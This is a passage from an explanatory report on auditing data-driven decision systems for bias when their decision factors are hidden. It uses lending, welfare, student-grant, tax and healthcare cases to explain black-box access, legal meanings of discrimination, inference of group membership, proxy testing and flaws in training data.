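# Auditing data-driven AI for bias when its decision factors are unknown

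## Data-driven systems, hidden decision factors and the meaning of bias

An audit for bias examines whether a decision-making system treats some groups of people worse than others, and whether the difference breaks a law or some other standard. Such audits are hardest with data-driven AI, which learns its decision rules from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Lenders use these systems to approve loans, and employers use them to sort job applications. Often nobody, including the people who built the system, can list its decision factors, which are the features of the input that change the output. The auditor then has no reliable statement of reasons to check and must look for bias by other means.

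A dispute in Vienna shows how little information an affected person may have about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In auditing terms, Dun & Bradstreet was the vendor, which builds a system, and the operator was the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. When CK asked for the reasoning, the vendor replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that score indicated very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had classed her as not creditworthy.

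An expert appointed by the Viennese court listed what CK would need to check the vendor's account: the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the vendor actually applied, and that a complex formula on its own would not be enough. In a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court suggested telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which would be more useful to her.

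Dun & Bradstreet withheld the details on the ground that they were a trade secret. A court can order a company to disclose trade secrets, but only if the company knows the information itself. In its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest Operations, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest sometimes did not know why its model had refused an applicant. When the model that generated reasons for refusals produced none, an employee had to work out the reason "without insight as to why the model declined the application". According to the office, staff who refused applicants by hand picked reasons from a menu, and versions of that menu omitted some of the educational variables that had lowered people's scores, so staff picked other reasons. Earnest denies the allegations but settled for $2.5 million in July 2025, as the office announced in *AG Campbell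 Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, told lenders that this duty applies even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify the reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular, its plainest statement on this point, in May 2025, but the statutory requirement remains.

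### Written rules and learned rules

Earnest's lending involved both kinds of rule. Until June 2023, under a written "knockout rule", it automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. Anyone who reads that rule can see the decision factor and work out whom it excludes. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was nearly as easy to understand, because staff had chosen its variables and their weights.

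To get a learned rule, the developer instead starts by collecting past cases, each with inputs (recorded facts such as income, debts and degree) and a label, the recorded outcome the system should predict, such as whether the borrower defaulted. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The lender can then enter a new applicant's details and get an output, such as a 7% chance of default. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, write this estimate as *p̂*(*y*|*x*), the predicted probability of outcome *y* given inputs *x*. In the simplest setting, the lender compares the estimate with a cut-off, *τ*. If *τ* is 8%, the applicant at 7% gets the loan and an applicant at 9% does not.

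People still choose the data, the label and the cut-off, but nobody writes the rule that connects the inputs to the estimate, and in a large model that rule may be impossible to state briefly. For example, a long commute might raise the estimated risk for tenants and lower it for homeowners, so there would be no single answer to whether commuting distance counts against applicants.

A lending model trained on past approvals rather than defaults predicts what the staff would have decided, not who will default. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest designed a later model, in part or in whole, to replicate decisions from its refinancing business. Underwriters there could override the earlier model until 2018, and internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. A close match between a model's predictions and labels like these would show only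 that the model copies the staff well.

The Earnest settlement distinguishes "inputs", which a model considers, from "weighted inputs", which affect the score. An auditor who obtains a full list of inputs therefore has only candidate decision factors, and still has to find out which of them affect the score.

### Four kinds of black box

Engineers call a system a black box when an observer cannot see, or cannot follow, how it turns inputs into outputs. The conclusions an auditor may draw depend on how much of the system is visible, and there are four main situations.

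Sometimes an auditor can see only a system's outputs. A journalist might collect 100 refusal letters from a lender and find that 60 went to women, with no record of what any applicant submitted. Perhaps more women applied, or perhaps the women who applied had larger debts. The pattern is worth investigating, but the journalist cannot attribute it to the system. Even a very strange output may have an ordinary cause in an input that outsiders have not seen.

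In other cases, often in online advertising, the auditor can see and vary some inputs while others stay hidden. A tester can state an age and sex on a new account and record which job adverts appear, but the platform may also use browsing history, location or that day's advertising bids. If the adverts differ with the stated sex, the tester can report that association, but one comparison cannot show that sex caused it, because a hidden input may have changed at the same time. Running many accounts with sex assigned at random makes coincidence less likely, although the tester still does not know how the hidden inputs affected the results.

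If all the inputs and outputs are visible, the auditor can change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes. Being able to submit inputs and see outputs, but not what happens in between, is called black-box access. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, two applications that differ in one entry and get different decisions prove that the entry is a decision factor, at least for that applicant. Proving the absence of bias is harder, because a test covers only a small part of what the system might face. A form with only 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and real forms are longer.

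Finally, a system can be open to inspection but too complex to understand. An auditor who has the code and every number in the model can do everything that black-box access allows, plus some further checks, such as confirming that a particular field never enters the calculation. But reading millions of numbers does not give the auditor a reason that a person could state. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted much the same point when it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently intelligible explanation.

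A system can be a different kind of black box to different people. CK had an output and a vague description of the inputs. A deployer that buys ready-made scores may see little more. The vendor can see the whole system but may still be unable to explain why one applicant failed, so opening the model to auditors does not settle the dispute over how much access they should have.

### Three meanings of bias

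People who disagree about whether a system is biased are often using the word for different things.

In statistics, bias is a systematic difference between estimates and the true value. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, contrasts it with random error, which balances out on average. If 50 of 1,000 borrowers default, a rate of 5%, a model whose estimates scatter widely but average 5% is imprecise, while one whose estimates average 8% is biased. Auditors also use the word when they compare one group with another instead of with the truth, for example when a model approves 70% of city applicants and 50% of rural ones. Bias in this first sense, a systematic difference in outputs, is not necessarily unfair, since lenders want their models to separate people with heavy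 debts from people without them.

The second meaning is an unfair difference, which involves a moral judgement. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine a lender whose algorithm turns down an applicant for having an Android phone instead of an Apple one. The phone may be a rough guide to income, but it is weak evidence of whether the applicant would repay, and the rejection penalises them for spending less on a handset. Many people would call this unfair, but it is lawful in the UK because spending habits, income and poverty are not protected attributes.

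A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids unequal treatment in a given setting. The UK's Equality Act lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. The setting is part of the definition. The Act binds employers, landlords, public bodies and providers of goods and services, but not someone choosing friends. The purpose counts too, since UK financial firms may use age to price risk. And the list varies by country. In a lending case described below, a Finnish tribunal objected to the use of the applicant's place of residence. In the UK, residence would at most be a proxy, an input that is not itself a protected attribute but carries information about one. (Finding out who belongs to which group is a separate difficulty for the auditor.)

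The third meaning, unlawful discrimination, only partly overlaps with the other two. An accurate prediction can be unlawful. Until 2012, insurers in the European Union could set premiums by sex based on actuarial data. The Court of Justice ended that practice, even though the data may well have described real differences in risk. A system can also break the law while showing no gap between groups. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of "screen out" under US disability law, where a person loses a job opportunity because a disability made them do badly on an assessment. Software might reject a qualified applicant because it cannot process their speech in a recorded interview, and a comparison of pass rates would not reveal this if disabled applicants as a whole passed as often as everyone else.

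### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment of a person because of a protected attribute. The nearest US term is disparate treatment. In Finland in 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not look at his income. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that an outside scoring service had given him points based on how common poor credit records were among people of his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 the national discrimination tribunal ordered the company to stop, with a conditional fine of €100,000. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the network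 of European equality bodies, states that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial regulator, has advised banks that they may use prohibited criteria as inputs only where the law provides a justification.

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US terms, occurs when a rule that looks neutral and applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height for shop staff, for example, excludes more women than men. In lending, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected to Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for the average rate of loan default at each college. Earnest included this figure in every refinancing applicant's score until September 2017. Although the figure contains nothing about race, the office alleged that using it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White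 ones, both in approvals and in loan terms.

A disadvantage of this kind is only part of the legal test for disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from a consumer law group fighting the rollback, describes disparate-impact liability as a ban on practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. An auditor's figures can establish the effect, but a court decides whether the lender had a good enough reason.

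Whether US lending law prohibits disparate impact is now in dispute. In April 2026 the CFPB completed a rule under which it will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the agency had never before held that the Act does not authorise such claims, and that it adopted the rule despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July, and two organisations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October to overturn it. Massachusetts had relied on the same Act a year earlier in its case about the college default figure. The reading of the Act does not change the measured effect on Black and Hispanic applicants, only whether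 that effect is a violation.

The British and American terms do not match exactly either. Much American writing on disparate treatment focuses on whether a protected attribute was among the inputs, which led some computer scientists to recommend deleting it. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that this is bad advice in the UK, where the issue is whether the attribute was the reason for the treatment. A rule can discriminate directly under UK law without a hostile motive or any mention of the attribute.

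Exact proxies are a hard case for the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Suppose that women reach state pension age at 60 and men at 65, and a business gives a discount to anyone over pension age. The rule looks neutral, but a woman of 62 gets the discount and a man of 62 does not, although they differ only in sex. UK courts have treated a criterion tied to unequal pension ages as direct discrimination because it corresponds exactly to sex. The classification matters because a defendant can try to justify indirect discrimination, whereas direct discrimination is allowed only under narrow exceptions.

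Learned rules make this harder. A model might rely on a combination of shopping records that matches sex in 98% of cases. The match is not exact, but the effect on applicants is almost the same as if it were. Sargeant and Magnusson found no UK legal guidance on the use of protected attributes in automated decisions, and it is not obvious where a court would draw the line. An auditor with only outcome figures also could not tell which kind of discrimination had occurred. If women get fewer loans, the decision factor might be sex, an exact proxy for it, or an ordinary input such as part-time work.

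### Tests and audits

A test is one measurement. Someone runs the system under stated conditions, records the outputs and calculates a result, such as loan approval rates of 62% for men and 55% for women. An audit is the wider process of gathering evidence, documenting it and judging it against stated criteria, which might come from a statute, a contract or the organisation's own policy. The gap of seven percentage points is a test result, while the conclusion that it breaches the bank's lending policy is an audit finding, because it relies on the policy as well as the number.

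Schwartz and colleagues report that US regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias, so two competent auditors could apply different criteria to the same test result and reach opposite findings. An audit can also find fault without running the system. The lender Earnest had a policy requiring its compliance officer to receive written certification that any new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the officer never received one. That allegation concerns paperwork, so it would stand even if all of Earnest's models were fair.

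When the decision factors are unknown, an auditor usually has to combine several kinds of evidence, since each bears on a different question.

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Training data and inputs | Could the system have learned a biased pattern from its examples? |
| Outcomes for each group | Do some groups get the favourable decision less often? |
| Decisions set against ground truth (the correct answers, where they exist) | Does the system make more mistakes about one group than another? |
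| Two versions of a case that differ in one attribute | Does that attribute change the decision in this case? |
| Data lineage (the record of where data came from, what changed it and which systems used it) | Where did a suspect piece of data enter, and how far did it spread? |
| Records of governance controls (rules and procedures meant to prevent, detect or correct faults) | Did the organisation have safeguards against bias, and did it follow them? |

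## Identifying protected groups and proxies

Most of an auditor's evidence comes from comparing groups, so the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to. Organisations often do not record this. A system can treat groups unequally even if it never receives the attribute that defines them, such as race, although some organisations regard leaving it out as a safeguard. Without that attribute, the auditor cannot measure the difference in treatment.

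### Why deleting the attribute does not remove bias

Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity from its records but keeps postcodes. It receives 1,000 applications from the north of a city, 800 of them from ethnic group B, and 1,000 from the south, 100 of them from group B. Northern borrowers have defaulted more often in the past, so the trained model approves 40% of northern applicants and 70% of southern ones, whatever their ethnicity. It therefore approves 390 of group B's 900 applications (43%) and 710 of the other 1,100 (65%). The lender can see that northerners are approved less often, but without ethnicity data it can't calculate the gap between group B and everyone else.

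Deleting the protected attribute can even leave everyone worse off. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a theoretical case in which the same input predicts different outcomes in different groups. For example, suppose that among people who recently changed jobs, 90% of group A repay their loans but only 20% of group B do, and that the figures are reversed for people who did not change jobs. If the groups are equally large, a lender that cannot see group membership estimates a 55% chance of repayment for every applicant. If it needs 60% to break even, it will not lend to anyone. Real data are rarely this extreme, and using the attribute to make decisions would often be unlawful.

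An organisation can record which protected groups people belong to without giving that information to the model, by keeping it in a separate file that only the auditor opens.

### Where data on group membership comes from

The simplest source is self-report, where people state their own sex or ethnicity. US mortgage records include applicants' self-reported race, but most other lending records do not. Credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, yet they may not require applicants to state it, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, point out. They may only invite applicants to volunteer the information, for checking compliance. Some people decline, and those who answer may differ from those who do not. (Missing race data also affected the audit of the hiring company pymetrics, described later.)

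Another option is linkage, in which the organisation sends its records to a body that already holds the missing attribute, usually a national statistics office. The office matches the records and returns only totals, such as the number of rejected applicants born abroad. The data are usually good and the auditor never learns any individual's origin, but the totals can be too coarse for small groups. If an office rounds to the nearest ten and withholds anything under ten, a table showing 10 rejections among 20 applicants could mean anything from 10 out of 24 (42%) to 14 out of 15 (93%). The auditor also has to decide in advance which tables to request.

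If neither source is available, the auditor can infer group membership from other facts about a person, usually their name and address. This doesn't require the person's cooperation, but it produces only a probability that they belong to the group.

### Inferring membership from name and address

The best-known US method for estimating a person's race or ethnicity is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of people with that person's surname who belong to a given group, then adjusts that share for where the person lives. The surname and location data both come from the census.

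Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and that 0.4% of group B but only 0.1% of everyone else live in a certain area. The auditor wants the probability that someone with that surname in that area belongs to group B. The calculation has three steps:

- Multiply the surname share by the area share for group B: 0.30 × 0.004 = 0.0012.
- Do the same for everyone else: 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007.
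- Divide the first result by the total of the two: 0.0012 / 0.0019 ≈ 0.63.

The address has raised the probability from 30% to about 63%. In general, for surname *s* and area *g*,

P(B | *s*, *g*) = P(B | *s*) P(*g* | B) / [P(B | *s*) P(*g* | B) + P(not B | *s*) P(*g* | not B)].

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. This is often false, because families and migrants from the same region tend to settle near each other. If members of group B with this surname were no more likely than other people to live in the area, the address would add no information and the right answer would still be 30%.

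The auditor can check the estimated probabilities of group membership against people whose group is known. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 63 of every 100 people with a 63% estimate belong to group B. Such estimates are useful for studying a population, but labelling all 100 people as members would misclassify about 37 of them.

### How errors change the measured gap

These errors matter because they are often related to the decision being audited. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two invented neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Group A has 70 members in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one, and everyone else belongs to group B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

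An auditor who knows only the addresses might apply a threshold, labelling each person with whichever group is more than 50% likely. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood then counts as group A and everyone in the poor one as group B, so the measured gap is 100 points. This method wrongly counts the 30 members of group B who got loans as group A.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead. Each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, which here gives the correct gap of 40 points. But weighting fails when the lender treats the two groups differently within a neighbourhood. In their second example, the lender approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The table shows the results, along with a third case in which group A has the higher rate in both neighbourhoods.

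| Approvals among neighbours | True gap | Gap using a threshold | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group B 10 points higher | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Group A 10 points higher | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The third case is the most worrying for an auditor who uses weights. The lender favours members of group A over their neighbours, which may be the clearest sign of discrimination, but the method understates the gap.

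Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' stated race. They inferred each applicant's race from the racial make-up of the neighbourhood and compared the results with the stated race. Thresholds exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weights understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the exaggeration and raised the share of applicants left without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

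According to Chen and colleagues, US regulators relied on BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics cited evidence that the method overstates disparities. An auditor who reports a gap based on inferred race should therefore give a range of possible values and explain the assumptions behind it.

### Inferred race and US tax audits

A study of US tax audits shows how to estimate who belongs to a protected group when the data doesn't record it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area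 that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. The average estimate was 12.2%, matching the Black share of the population in census figures.

They calculated the gap in two ways that tend to err in opposite directions. Weighting each taxpayer by their estimated probability of being Black gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This estimate of the gap is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability.

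The second method fits a straight line relating the audit rate to that probability, then subtracts the line's value at 0% from its value at 100%. It gave a gap of 1.34 percentage points. This estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, those with higher estimated probabilities are audited more. That could happen if, for instance, Black people with distinctively Black names have lower incomes than other Black people, and people with lower incomes are audited more.

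The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to check whether both conditions held. Both did, so the researchers treat the two results as lower and upper limits. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. North Carolina may not be typical, but voter records from six other states gave similar results.

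The range depends heavily on those conditions. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), Nathan Kallus and colleagues developed a more cautious method, which calculates every gap consistent with the available data. Elzayn and colleagues found that, on the tax data, the method could not establish whether Black taxpayers faced more or fewer audits than other taxpayers. The North Carolina records, where race was known, justify the narrower range.

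Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. Black claimants also tended to underreport more tax, but the gap in audit rates remained among claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

The researchers then simulated different selection rules using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. A rule designed to find overclaimed credits, which is the stated purpose of the IRS's main programme for these claimants, selected Black claimants more often than others, while a rule designed to find the most underreported tax of any kind selected them less often. The largest sums came from people with hidden business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Much of the disparity therefore came from a policy choice about which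 errors to pursue, and removing race from the data did not prevent it.

### Linked records and Dutch student grants

In the case of DUO, the Dutch student grant agency, auditors eventually obtained official data. From 2012 to 2023, DUO checked whether students who received the grant for living away from home had really moved out. It gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. Staff then chose whom to investigate from the list of scored students. People had written the scoring rule, so its decision factors were known, but its effect on ethnic minorities was unknown.

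In June 2023 journalists claimed that more than 95% of students appealing against decisions by DUO, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education, had a migration background. DUO could not check this because EU privacy law had kept it from collecting data on students' origins, according to *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that DUO hired to investigate. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that investigators at first had to rely on surnames and estimates. The accounting firm PwC used migration statistics for each postcode and could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases alike.

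DUO then sent students' citizen numbers, scores and inspection results to Statistics Netherlands, which matched them to records of where students and their parents were born. In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands returned totals for 1,401 groups of students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it rounded these totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

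The results appear in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), whose title means "preventing bias". In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 students with the grant had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent had been born outside Europe. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

- 2.0 times as likely to get a high risk score
- 6.2 times as likely to be picked by staff for a check
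- 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing wrong.

The first two figures suggest that the scoring rule caused only part of the problem. Even among students with high scores, staff picked those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual employees and suggested that the working instructions might be responsible, for example because they ruled out visits to student housing. An audit of the scores alone would have missed the disparity in how staff selected students.

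The 2019 figures show that the definition of a group can change what an audit finds. That year, students with a non-European background got high scores at 0.9 times the rate of students of Dutch origin. But this category combined students who had themselves migrated with students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents. Many in the first group got no score because DUO did not know where their parents lived, while the second group was still overrepresented among the high scores. Staff also continued to pick students from the combined category more often, at 3.6 times the rate for students of Dutch origin.

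Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. Their software sorted 214,599 of the 2014 students into clusters with similar characteristics and looked for clusters with unusually many high scores. In one cluster, mostly vocational students living near their parents, 50% had high scores, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. Using the official totals, the researchers estimated that 41% of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. Clustering can therefore help an auditor decide where to look. But the software sorted students by the same three characteristics that the rule used, so it was bound to find something like the rule, and the researchers still needed the official data to connect the result to migration.

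The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and in November 2024 announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

### Testing for proxies

Once auditors know who belongs to which group, they can start looking for proxies by measuring how well the system's inputs predict the protected attribute. For a learned model with many inputs, an auditor would train a second model to predict, for example, each applicant's sex from the other information on the form. If half the applicants are women and the predictions are right 90% of the time, that information reveals a lot about sex, even if no single entry predicts it well.

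Accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of applicants belong to the majority, a model that always guesses "majority" is right 90% of the time even though it has learned nothing. Auditors can avoid this problem by averaging the error rates for the two groups. Here the rates are 0% and 100%, so the average is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Because there were only three inputs, Algorithm Audit could look for proxies by comparing percentages. Education level and distance from parents were both strong proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest levels of vocational education but 13.2% of those at university. They made up 42.1% of students living up to a kilometre from their parents but 11.1% of those living more than 50 kilometres away.

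A strong proxy is still only a candidate decision factor, because a postcode might predict ethnicity very well but have no effect on the score. A proxy that does affect the score can also reduce a disparity. Age was also related to migration background at DUO, where 43.2% of grant recipients aged 25 to 50 had a non-European background. But the rule gave higher scores to younger students, so using age reduced the disparity.

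The auditor therefore also needs to measure how the model behaves when information about the group is removed. Philip Adler and colleagues published an early method for this in 2016. They altered the other inputs until those inputs no longer revealed the protected attribute, ran the unchanged model on the altered data and measured how much accuracy it lost. They called this loss the attribute's indirect influence, meaning its influence through other inputs. The method needs only black-box access and data on who belongs to which group.

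Suppose the typical commute is 10 kilometres for men and 30 for women. The auditor changes both to 20 and adjusts the other distances so that both sexes have the same range and spread, keeping each person's rank within their own sex. Distance then no longer reveals sex. If the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, up to six percentage points of its accuracy came from information related to sex. If accuracy stays at 80%, the model probably made little use of that information, even if commuting distance predicted sex well.

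This test has some problems. Two altered inputs might together reveal the attribute even if neither does alone. The altered applications may also be unlike any in the training data, which could itself lower the model's accuracy. A loss of accuracy does not show which group the information had harmed, so the auditor should also compare each group's approval rate before and after the change.

The hardest problem is that an input can be both a proxy and relevant to the decision. A student registered 500 metres from their parents may well be more likely to live with them, which is what DUO wanted to know. But distance was also one of the strongest proxies for migration background. Altering the distance removes both kinds of information, so a fall in accuracy would not show which one the model had relied on.

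One way to test whether an input is more than a proxy for a protected group is to check whether it predicts the outcome within each group. If students living near their parents misused the grant more often among both Dutch-origin and non-European students, distance would have some relevance of its own. This test requires checks on randomly chosen students, because DUO's ordinary inspections found more misuse wherever inspectors looked harder. DUO had carried out some random checks, but too few for Algorithm Audit to establish whether misuse was more common in one group than another.

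Even when a factor is relevant, an organisation can justify indirect discrimination under EU law only if it has a legitimate aim and its method is appropriate and necessary. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for DUO's risk factors. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, a Dutch state commission on discrimination recommended that public services stop using data-driven profiling altogether, because characteristics such as postcode, education and income so easily introduce prohibited distinctions.

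### The law on using sensitive data to detect bias

The privacy rules that left DUO without data on origin exist for good reason, since a list of people's ethnicity or religion can leak or be used to discriminate. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so an auditor can usually compare men with women more easily than one ethnic group with another. Inferring ethnicity from names does not clearly avoid the restriction, since the result is still information about a person's ethnicity.

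The EU's AI Act creates an exception for finding and correcting bias. In its original 2024 form, the exception covered only providers (roughly, vendors) of high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring and lending. The EU published an amending regulation on 24 July 2026 (CMS, *Guide on AI Omnibus*, 2026), and it took effect three days later (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). The exception is now in a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

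The text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the use of special categories only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on the exception must meet the same conditions:

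- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
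- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The emphasis on strict necessity matches what the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they also asked for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

Some of these conditions could make audits harder. If a statistics office can supply adequate totals, an organisation may struggle to show that it needs to hold data on individuals. The ban on access by other parties also seems to prevent a company from relying on Article 4a to give an outside auditor its data on applicants' ethnicity. The company might have to run the auditor's calculations itself and share only the totals, and the auditor would then have to trust that the company had done them correctly.

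The exception might not have helped DUO at all. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a points rule written by officials may not qualify. And for the organisations that the 2026 amendment added, Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. (Other duties under the Act are a matter for the discussion of governance controls.)

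## Checking the training data and the inputs

Once an auditor knows which group each person belongs to, the earliest place to look for bias is the training data. If the data leaves out part of the population, or if its labels are wrong more often for one group, the model may repeat the fault in its decisions. The auditor can check this without understanding the model's rules, but needs the data or someone with access to it who is willing to run the calculations.

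### Who is in the data

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its welfare recipients for fraud risk and picked about 1,000 of the highest scorers for investigation each year. The city had trained the model on people it had already investigated. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code through public records requests. It got the training data by accident, because the city had left individual records in the source code of some charts. People under 27 made up 6.9% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset would have included about 880 of them, but the training data included 52. Yet age had more effect on the score than any other input, and younger people scored higher.

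To find such gaps, the auditor compares each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the system will assess. In Rotterdam, those people were welfare recipients, not the city's residents as a whole. People under 27 made up 0.4% of the training data, about one-seventeenth of their share of welfare recipients.

A dataset can match the current applicants and still leave out people who were deterred from applying. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*, imagine an employer so well known for rejecting women that only unusually strong women apply. The employer then tries to repair its reputation by accepting men and women at equal rates. A model trained on those decisions would hold women to a higher standard, although the selection rates would look equal. Comparing the applicants with official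 workforce figures would at least show that women were underrepresented.

The auditor should also ask how each case got into the data. Rotterdam's cases came from random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, for example of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose investigators find fraud in 40% of cases that start with a tip and in 10% of themed cases, for men and women alike. If 80% of the women in the data but only 20% of the men came from tips, and the rest came from themed investigations, the records will show fraud by 34% of the women and 16% of the men. Comparing men and women within each source would show that the difference comes from how the cases were selected. Lighthouse Reports could not run this check because the city did not release the fraud labels.

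Unrepresentative selection can distort everyone's scores too. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had a fraud label, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Unless the developer corrects for this, the model will overestimate everyone's risk.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

A label usually stands in for something harder to record. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) uses the term label bias for cases where the recorded label differs systematically from the outcome that matters. This fault is especially difficult for auditors because a model can predict its label very accurately and still treat one group badly.

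The best-known example comes from US healthcare. Many health systems use commercial software to choose seriously ill patients for programmes that provide extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. The tool calculated each patient's risk score from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The extra help was meant for the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the training label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

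The researchers found the problem without reading the model's rules. A large hospital gave them the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with the patients' self-reported race, later medical records and bills. They could therefore compare the same scores with two outcomes.

The system's predictions of cost showed little bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who had checked the system only against its own label, cost, would probably have passed it.

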